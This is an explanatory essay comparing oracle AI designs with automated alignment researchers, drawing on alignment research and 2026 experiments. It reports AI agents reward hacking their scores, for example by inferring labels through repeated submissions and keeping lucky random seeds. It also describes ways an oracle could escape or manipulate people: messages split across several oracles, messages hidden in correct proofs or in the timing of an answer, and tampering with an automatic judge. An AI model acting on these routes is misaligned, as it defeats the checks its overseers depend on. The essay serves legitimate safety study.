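# The output of automated alignment researchers compared with low-bandwidth oracles

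## What are oracle AIs and automated alignment researchers?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. With present systems, much of this work is correcting faults that people can see, such as an assistant that flatters its users or a coding model that cheats on its tests. The harder problem is aligning systems more capable than the people in charge of them. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Its training methods at the time relied on human supervision, and OpenAI did not expect people to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

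Oracle AIs and automated alignment researchers are two ways to get a capable AI to help with this problem. The older idea is an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human direction. "Agent" here means a system that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and acting on the result.

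### Oracle AIs

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford gave the oracle idea its first long treatment in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at the human level, and they worried that a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had turned out to be harder than expected, so they examined the restricted case of an oracle.

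An oracle has no robot body, bank account or internet connection, so it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. This made the design attractive for alignment because people could get help with the problem before they had solved all of it. They could ask the oracle whether a proposed design contains a flaw, or which of several training methods is most likely to work, and use the answers to build a safer system with wider powers.

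The main risk from an oracle is its effect on the people who read its answers. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, warned that people would still be open to traps and social engineering (manipulation that exploits trust), or might become dependent on the oracle. An answer could be a computer program that does more than its reader realises. Armstrong nevertheless judged oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", and pointed out that people could add further precautions. The comparison is easy to accept for a single system, since answering questions is only one of the things an unrestricted AI could do. It is less helpful for comparing different systems, such as a superintelligent oracle and an agent no cleverer than a good human researcher.

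### Measuring an answer in bits

One precaution is to limit how much the oracle can say, measured in bits. The answer to a yes/no question carries one bit, because it picks out one of two possibilities. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, so two bits distinguish four answers, three distinguish eight, and five distinguish 32.

A choice among *m* answers carries at most log₂(*m*) bits, and it can carry less. If the reader already knows that the oracle will almost certainly say yes, they learn very little from a yes.

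Bandwidth is the amount of information, measured in bits, that an AI can pass to people or to the world. A low-bandwidth oracle may only choose from a short list of allowed answers or send a few bits. A page of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits when stored at eight bits per character. Because English is predictable, the page's information content is several times smaller, but it is still thousands of bits. Researchers later built a formal oracle design around low bandwidth, and the argument for its safety depends partly on the answers being short.

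### The plan to automate alignment research

By 2022, language models had made a different kind of help look possible. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They thought it very difficult to find one solution that would work for AI of any capability, so they proposed building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and using it to help align its successors. Human researchers would spend more and more of their effort reviewing the work of AI systems and less producing their own. One risk they listed was that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous without proper alignment, in which case the plan could not start.

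Leike gave a fuller defence that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where the target is a "minimal viable product", the business term for a first version just good enough to use. His automated researcher was still close to an oracle. It would not need an internet connection, contact with large numbers of people, permission to run arbitrary code, a persistent memory or goals of its own. Leike granted that leaving these out would not stop a very smart system that wanted to break out, but he valued it as a safety margin that would last for a while.

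The case rests on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In support, Leike noted that most computer scientists believe many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, and that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. His best evidence on research came from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a given paper.

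That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. Committees can also agree and be wrong if they share a blind spot. Leike limited his conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and he named cases where producing something can be easier than evaluating it. It is easier to write one's own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is genuine. It may be easier to rewrite a piece of code than to find a flaw that someone has hidden in it, especially if running the code is too risky. He added that alignment research needs scrutiny because it would shape the next generation of AI systems, and so offers an AI a path to power over people.

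On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, the host summed up the plan as working out how to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

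The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had defined how to count the 20 per cent. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes struggling for computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August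 Schulman and Wu, who wrote the 2022 plan with Leike, had also left.

The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it never got far enough to show whether an automated alignment researcher would work. Its end is therefore evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but little evidence about whether the approach is sound.

Leike moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the idea carried on there. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he reported that Claude was writing almost all of the research code, running standard experiments mostly on its own and doing most of the reading of transcripts (records of what models did in tests). He considered the automated alignment researcher "in sight". The confinement in the 2022 proposal was largely gone, since an agent that runs experiments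 has to run code. In 2026 Anthropic researchers went further and had agents look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches the whole plan as a sequence of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1. Together they produce a safety assessment, which combines the evidence into an estimate of how likely it is that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to align Agent N+2. Humans delegate a larger share of the research at each step. The plan assumes that the initial agent is not scheming and relies on the hope that each increase in capability is small enough for the previous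 agent to manage.

### Judging the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the plan at length in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" and defines it as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues for aiming at it because building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might manage to build the researcher but need its help for everything after that. They could still supervise the research at that point, and could let it run and intervene only when they see a problem.

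Carlsmith distinguishes between looking for problems by evaluating an output and by evaluating the process that made it. A reader who works through the claims in a string theory textbook is evaluating the output. A reader who cannot follow the physics, but trusts the book because of the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review behind it, is evaluating the process.

Most real judgements mix the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence, because he could easily make it up.

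The example bears on the 2022 claim about evaluation. Researchers reviewing a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so a reviewer may have to rely more on the paper itself. Carlsmith suggests two ways to gather evidence about the process behind a paper. Researchers can train an AI on problems they can grade and test whether its good performance carries over to harder ones. They can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. A scheming AI could pass the tests by behaving well whenever it noticed one, and some might also mislead researchers who look inside the model.

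The difficulty also varies with the kind of work. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the examples of proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them, for example about what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but others are hard even for experts. Researchers at Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and looked for pairs on which experienced researchers agreed, yet they put human agreement with the final labels at only 77 per cent.

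Fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research. A team trying to make a model more capable can train it, score it on a benchmark and try again. But alignment researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous model to find out whether it misbehaves, so they have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or tests of honesty, and judge how far the results apply to dangerous models.

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. One method breaks a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer. In another, two AI systems debate the question in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can work on arbitrarily difficult tasks. In his example, a large team of untrained online workers would probably fail to assess new string theory research, no matter how finely the task was divided or how many debates they heard.

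Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them. Part of his answer is that if the agents have poor taste in research questions, they can compensate by trying many ideas, keeping the findings that look interesting and repeating those experiments until people have confidence in them.

A low-bandwidth oracle's safety comes from how little it outputs. A five-bit answer leaves little room for manipulation, but it also gives the reader no argument to examine. An automated alignment researcher, by contrast, is useful because it produces a great deal, and people must either check each method, program and paper or take it on trust.

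## Why would limiting an AI to short answers make it safer?

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke formalized the case for short answers. They assume that the confinement works perfectly, so the oracle can't hack its way out. But the oracle might still use its answers to manipulate people, a danger Armstrong had already warned of, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

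Nobody knows how capable such an oracle would be, or how easily its answers would deceive people. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore assume the worst case, an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape. "Wants" means only that the oracle picks the output that brings it the most reward, and that escaping brings the largest reward possible. They reason that a design that is safe against this oracle should also be safe against weaker ones.

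In their model, people ask a question and the oracle chooses one output from a set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Most of these outputs just end the episode, a self-contained run after which the oracle receives all its reward for that run. At least one output, e, leads to the oracle's release. Any intelligent oracle in this position will choose e, whatever the question.

The low-bandwidth design prevents the oracle from sending e, even though it would still prefer to. The designers write a list L of allowed answers, make sure that none of them could lead to an escape, and let the oracle choose only from L. In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would let the oracle escape.

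Designers who want more general answers can limit their length. They estimate K, the size of the smallest dangerous message, and allow only messages shorter than K. This way they don't have to read every possible answer, of which there are more than a million at 20 bits, but safety depends on not overestimating K.

The argument is appealing partly because it does not get weaker as the oracle gets smarter. A smarter oracle would be better at finding a dangerous message among billions of possible ones, but it could not find one in a list that contains none.

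### Rewarding a choice from a list

An oracle that can't escape still needs a reason to answer well. The list settles which answers are possible, and the reward settles what the question is. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, its users act on the answer, and at the end of the week the oracle receives

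R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company, counting the best performer as 1. With five companies, choosing the best performer earns (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1. Choosing the runner-up earns 0.75, the next two earn 0.5 and 0.25, and the worst performer earns nothing.

The formula favours the company with the highest expected score, which may not be the one most likely to win. Suppose company A has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first and otherwise finishes last, while company B always finishes second. The oracle's average reward is 0.4 for naming A and 0.75 for naming B, so it names B, which never comes first. Users who wanted the likeliest winner would have to set the reward at 1 for first place and 0 for any other.

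Users do not always have to write down the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what its users will approve of, so they could also ask it questions where people know a good answer only when they see it. If the list contains research projects, users can fund the one the oracle picks and another drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which they can judge entirely subjectively.

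People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer may change the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would be best with the oracle silent is still best after the oracle responds. Forecasting an earthquake meets this condition because the forecast does not affect the earthquake. The share question may fail it, because investors might rush to buy whatever the oracle names. The oracle could then name the weakest of the five companies and still be right. Any of the five answers might come true this way, so the oracle would be choosing the outcome instead of predicting it. The short list does not prevent this, but it limits the oracle to five outcomes that people have had a chance to consider beforehand.

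### Two safe answers can make a dangerous one

The list of permitted answers protects people only against harm from a single answer. An oracle whose reward depended on the state of the world many questions later could spread a dangerous message across several answers, each of them on the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the reward end with the episode, so that the oracle optimizes only the reward for its next output and gains nothing by starting a message that would take effect later.

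Splitting an answer among several oracles brings back the risk of a dangerous message. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the remaining five. Each oracle chooses among 32 messages that the designers trust, but the reader sees one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, which nobody has shown to be safe. If one pair spells out a message that would lead the reader to release both oracles, each oracle can supply its half, and both then collect far more reward than an honest answer would have earned.

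The trick fails if people can verify the first half before they ask for the second. They run one oracle, check its five bits, reward and terminate it, and only then start the other. If only the correct first half passes the check, the oracle can't use those bits for anything else. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for low-bandwidth oracles break down into small parts, each verified independently before people go on to the next.

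Many questions can't be split into parts that can be checked separately. For example, a ten-bit lock code can't be split this way, because trying half the code on the lock doesn't show whether that half is right. Finding a fault in a program might work, because one oracle could name the faulty module, engineers could confirm the answer by testing that module alone, and another oracle could then name the faulty function inside it.

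A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the work, described how oracles could coordinate without any contact or later episode. An oracle might reason that earlier oracles faced the same choice and probably reasoned as it does. If it gives a dangerous answer, that is evidence that an earlier oracle did too, and so that someone is about to free the current oracle before it shuts down. An oracle that considered only the effects its answer causes would not be swayed by this, so the safety of the design depends partly on how the oracle makes decisions.

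### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke also present an alternative design, the counterfactual oracle, which can give answers of any length or content. It has no incentive to manipulate anyone, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which the answer goes to an automatic system and people never see it. The system waits for events to unfold, compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down at once, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is

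R = I_E S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity the question is about, such as a share price in three months, o is the oracle's forecast, and S(F, o) scores its accuracy. I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. A persuasive message earns the oracle zero, because its episode ends before anyone reads the message.

The score must be a "proper scoring rule", which has its highest average when the forecaster reports its true expectation. One example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If a share price is equally likely to end at 10 or 20, a forecast of 15 scores −25 on average, while a forecast of 10 scores −50. Any strictly convex differentiable function g gives a proper rule, g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Taking g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule apart from a term in F², which does not depend on the forecast. If erasures happen once in 100 episodes, every average score is a hundredth as large,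 but the best forecast stays the same.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the first company made 25, the next made 24, and so on down to zero. If people saw it, their reaction changed the profit to 70 per cent of what the company would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 instead made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when people saw a forecast of 6. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not.

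An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would score higher by forecasting 10.5 for that company, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 is exactly 10.5 and publishing the forecast would make it true. The counterfactual oracle gives up that accuracy and reports what would have happened if it had said nothing. The experiment shows that the counterfactual oracle's reward can produce this kind of forecast, but it doesn't test safety, because a network this simple could not manipulate anyone.

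Sometimes people need a forecast of a world without the oracle. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that lead them to prevent the danger, which would make the predictions false. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the AI uses for planning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the original design as a diagram of causes and effects and finds that it removes the incentive to influence the real world, because the real world no longer affects the reward.

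The automatic system must be able to score the answer without human help, which limits the questions people can ask. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure and the system can read the result. People also must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to another oracle, because the original oracle could anticipate this and would then forecast a world in which people had read the replacement's answer.

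Commenters in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* doubted that the design removes the danger. One argued that it moves the difficulty to the automatic judge, which would have to withstand a superintelligence with no human allowed to look. The oracle's best strategy might be to tamper with the judge so that it always agrees with the oracle. Another worried that the oracle might produce a dangerous message by accident during learning, while it is still trying out answers and people read almost all of them. The reply was that the chance of producing one at random is very small unless something pushes the oracle towards it. This is convincing for long messages, where dangerous ones should be a tiny fraction of the total, but the objection about the judge has no comparable answer.

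### What people wanted to ask

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask either kind of oracle. The entries to his *Contest* give a good idea of what the designs could do in practice.

Two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize. One, by the commenter William_S, used the oracle to criticise a plan for building an aligned AI. People would list lines of thought that might expose problems with the plan, and the oracle would pick one. People would then choose another at random, spend a fixed time on both, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. With 64 items on the list, the answer would take six bits. The other winning entry, by Wei Dai, would have the oracle predict where to find evidence of the most serious crime under way or being planned. Wei Dai also proposed a "bug finder", which would name a location in a program and a type of bug for experts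 to look for there.

In each of these cases, the oracle tells people where to look, and they judge what they find for themselves. A few bits can then be very useful, but checking a single answer can take a lot of work. In William_S's scheme, a research team might spend weeks learning whether six bits were good advice.

The crime entry stretches the meaning of "low-bandwidth". Its list of answers combines coordinates anywhere on Earth with places to search, such as a basement or a browser history. If the coordinates identify a ten-metre square, the answer takes more than 40 bits, far above the five-bit limit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. Nobody could read through a list that long.

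Some entries showed how to set the reward correctly. One proposed asking the oracle whether an earthquake of a given size would strike a given area in a given period. A "yes" earns 1/p − 1 if the earthquake comes and −1 if it doesn't, while a "no" earns nothing. The oracle then says yes only when it estimates the chance is above p. With p set at 10 per cent, a correct warning earns 9 and a false alarm loses 1, so the average reward for "yes" is positive only when the chance is above 10 per cent.

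Other entries had no workable way to reward the oracle. People wanted to ask whether AI safety is solvable, or whether they could trust the oracle, and Armstrong replied that they had to supply a list of answers and a way to check them. A late entrant proposed having the oracle choose the paragraph of an alignment proposal most worth further study, with researchers rating their own progress at the end. The entrant admitted that this rewards apparent insight more than real insight, and Armstrong agreed that the problem would remain until people could measure real insight.

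The counterfactual oracle attracted more ambitious questions. According to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best of them sped up human work by having the oracle report what people would have achieved without it. Wei Dai won this prize too. One of the winning ideas was to ask for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, over some future period. If the oracle's answer was erased, its reward would depend on how closely that answer matched the real posts. Another commenter applied the same method to an essay on the importance of coffee to the US economy. If the answer was erased, an expert would write the best essay possible, and the oracle would be scored on how similar its own essay was. This commenter noted that the method would give only human-level work. It would still save the expert's time whenever the answer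 was not erased.

The forum idea's apparent safety depends on people reading only what they would have written anyway. The AI predicts everything that would have appeared on the forum, though, which could include posts by another, hostile AI that arose in the meantime. Wei Dai suggested using a private forum instead.

A commenter called cousin_it then showed that the problem is general. If people ask an oracle for the message they will want to send back to themselves in a week, and a hostile AI takes over during that week, the hostile AI writes the message. If oracles are in constant use and their forecasts overlap, one oracle's answer can carry a message from the next, and a hostile AI could use this chain to influence answers given decades earlier. Armstrong awarded $150 for this, the largest of the consolation prizes. A partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using oracles for the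 length of a forecast whenever an erasure occurs. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that appears within a single forecast can still write the answer.

Short answers have a milder version of this problem. Wei Dai had also proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle to pick the best course of action from a list. As cousin_it pointed out, if one of the listed actions would stop a hostile AI, the oracle might recommend a different one that lets the hostile AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward.

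### Hidden messages in correct proofs

A computer can check a formal proof line by line however long it is, but a correct proof can still hide a message. One entrant suggested having an oracle solve mathematical problems while a second system checked the proofs, on the assumption that a correct proof in a formal language could not hide a message. Armstrong replied that this is never safe to assume, and that he could easily write correct proofs with messages in them by adding extra lemmas (intermediate results) and unnecessary steps. If a proof contains 100 places where two steps could go in either order, the order can carry 100 bits, and the checker will accept every version.

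Commenters proposed removing the oracle's freedom to choose among proofs by requiring it to give the shortest one. It would also have to convince the checker that no shorter proof exists, using an argument that people never see. If several proofs tied for shortest, a fixed rule such as alphabetical order could select one. Another commenter warned that proofs only a superintelligence could find might be very long, with room for many arbitrary decisions.

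*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* develops the idea into a procedure. The AI sends its proof to a checking program, which outputs a single bit for "correct proof received" and discards the proof. People then recover the proof by asking yes/no questions. They first find the length of the shortest proof by asking, for different values of n, whether one exists with fewer than n symbols. They then reconstruct it piece by piece by asking whether a proof of that length begins with a given string. A "no" is harder to confirm than a "yes" because it means that no such proof exists, so for "no" answers the procedure relies on interactive proofs, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover.

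Limiting an AI to short answers can make it safer because it reduces how many messages the AI can choose between. If a question allows only one answer, the AI has no choice to make, so an answer thousands of bits long can be as safe as a short one.

An AI limited in this way can still refuse to answer, and might do so strategically to steer people towards particular questions and plans, a problem that *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes as potentially fatal to the approach. It can also choose when to answer. A yes/no reply that may arrive in any of 60 distinguishable seconds can convey 120 different signals, or almost seven bits, which is more than a five-bit limit allows. Releasing every answer at the same fixed time prevents this. The larger limitation is that very few alignment questions have a precise mathematical statement to prove.

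### How short is short enough?

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no method for estimating K, the length of the smallest dangerous message. They say only that designers who are unsure of K may have to use a much shorter list than they would like. One contest entrant suggested asking the oracle how many bits it would need to significantly harm people. But an oracle trying to escape would have an incentive to overstate the number, and people could disprove its answer only by suffering the harm.

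K also depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless as a forecast of rain, but another entrant wanted to ask the oracle whether to release an AI that its makers believed was aligned. A one-bit answer to that question could do all the damage, and a commenter warned against letting the oracle use that answer to control people. Reading a list of answers alongside the question would reveal this danger, but limiting their length would not.

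In *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, Elliot Mckernon tries to define a threshold by measuring what the AI knows. Mckernon reasons that an agent needs some minimum amount of information about its surroundings to achieve anything in them, so an AI with less information than the easiest escape requires is contained, however intelligent it is. The definition gives no figure for that minimum. Mckernon also discusses a counterexample from the researcher John Wentworth, in which a short password unlocks a long message, so a few bits bring an enormous gain. Mckernon answers that the password is useless to an AI that cannot then open the message. This answer does not work for a limit on what an AI may say, because its readers can open the message. They have libraries, laboratories and the internet, and a few bits might be enough to tell them where to look.

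A separate weakness is the assumption that the oracle cares about the reward its designers wrote down. When a commenter on *Oracle paper* asked whether this amounted to assuming that the AI would play nice, Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its goal and so can, in theory, make that goal end with the episode. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to this kind of argument from incentives in the *Contest* discussion, because showing that manipulation earns no reward does not show that training will find a system that never manipulates. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought that most systems that develop their own goals in training would care about more than the erased episodes.

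This objection is more serious for the counterfactual oracle, whose safety depends entirely on its motive because nothing else stops it from writing a dangerous answer. A low-bandwidth oracle with the wrong goal may give bad advice, but it still can't send a message that is not on the list of allowed answers. This protection weakens over many questions, because only the episodic reward keeps the oracle from spreading a message across its answers.

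Limiting an AI to short answers also limits how much people can learn from it. In *AI box question*, someone asked why people could not simply restrict a superintelligence to replies such as "yes", "no" and "maybe". One answer was that this might work in theory, but it was unclear how such restricted access could save the world. Even at one bit per character, a page of 3,000 characters contains as much information as 600 five-bit answers. If each answer took a week to verify before the next question, as in the share example, receiving that much information would take more than eleven years. A research agent can write the page in under a minute.

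## What do automated alignment researchers produce?

The most detailed evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026. Researchers in its fellowship programme ran both with Anthropic staff. In the April experiment, agents looked for better ways to train a strong AI model using a weaker one. In the August experiment, they looked for training methods that make models less likely to deceive people, flatter them or misbehave in eight other ways. Both were outcome-graded tasks, which means a computer could score the result without a person judging the method.

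In each case, the agents mainly produced a training method, which is a program that prepares data and uses it to adjust an existing model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They also produced code, test scores and notes for one another, and in August they wrote a short paper about each method.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) had their agents work on how to train a strong model when its supervisor makes mistakes, a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. Nobody can yet test this with people supervising a much smarter AI, so researchers imitate it with two existing models. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to outperform its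 teacher instead of copying the mistakes.

The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (A − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels, and A is the strong model's accuracy with the method under test. If W is 60 per cent and S is 80 per cent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 per cent has a PGR of 0.5. The PGR is negative if the strong model ends up less accurate than its teacher.

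The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Both were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had an isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings, a store for code and a server that scored their predictions. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight. After that, the agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. In five days they worked a combined 800 hours and raised the PGR to 0.97. This cost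 about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, while the agents had 800 hours and started with the people's code. The result is still impressive, because the agents found nearly all the improvement available on this test for less than many researchers earn in two months.

Some of the winning ideas were simple. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and scored 0.68. Another kept only the half whose labels best matched the way the student already grouped similar texts, and scored 0.75. A more elaborate method trained 16 versions of the student, combined their answers, and scored 0.93. Wen and colleagues report that they could understand and verify the agents'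 solutions in far less time than it would have taken to propose them. This supports Leike's 2022 claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it, at least when people already know from automatic scores which methods are worth reading.

The agents needed only a little direction. Without separate starting points, all nine soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was just under three times the human one. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also made them perform worse, because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

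### Results on other tasks

The server scored predictions against the test set, and the agents could submit any number of times. The 0.97 therefore partly reflects how well the agents fitted their methods to that particular test. For a stricter check, the researchers applied two of the best methods to new tasks, judging maths answers and code. They adjusted settings but did not change the methods.

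Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code than for maths.

The researchers also adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. The Decoder wrote in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production".

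That describes the trial accurately, but the trial was narrow. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, so we don't know whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked. They also tried only one simple way of extracting the model's preferences and suspect that this was the problem. Even so, they concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

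The agents also reward hacked, raising their scores in ways that did not achieve what the scores were meant to measure. On maths, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents trained many copies of a model from different random starting values and kept the luckiest. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

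None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the hacked entries they found. They had made the chat task the main one because it was the hardest to cheat on.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved from one research problem to ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measured. For each kind, they chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. A team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Across the ten problems, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

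Each team had three to five benchmarks to improve at once. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap that a method closes between the original model and a perfect result:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A single low share lowers it sharply. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and one share of zero or less makes the overall score zero.

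The table lists the best method's overall score for each failure and how long the agents took to beat the best idea from human researchers. The figures come from the first version of the study, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
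| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | States something it holds to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
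| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

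A method's weakest benchmark limits its overall result. For sycophancy, the winning method closed 68 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 per cent on another, so its overall 26 per cent implies that it closed only about 8 per cent on the third.

The researchers tested in several ways whether the agents had fixed the behaviour or only raised the scores. They hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten. The gains also held when they applied methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Finally, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and talks to the model for up to five turns. An AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. In these audits, the agents' methods did better than the original model on almost every failure.

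The audits also show how much misbehaviour remained. On deception, the winning method closed 82 per cent of the benchmark gap but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7. The audit score for prompt injection fell much further, from 8.7 to 2.1.

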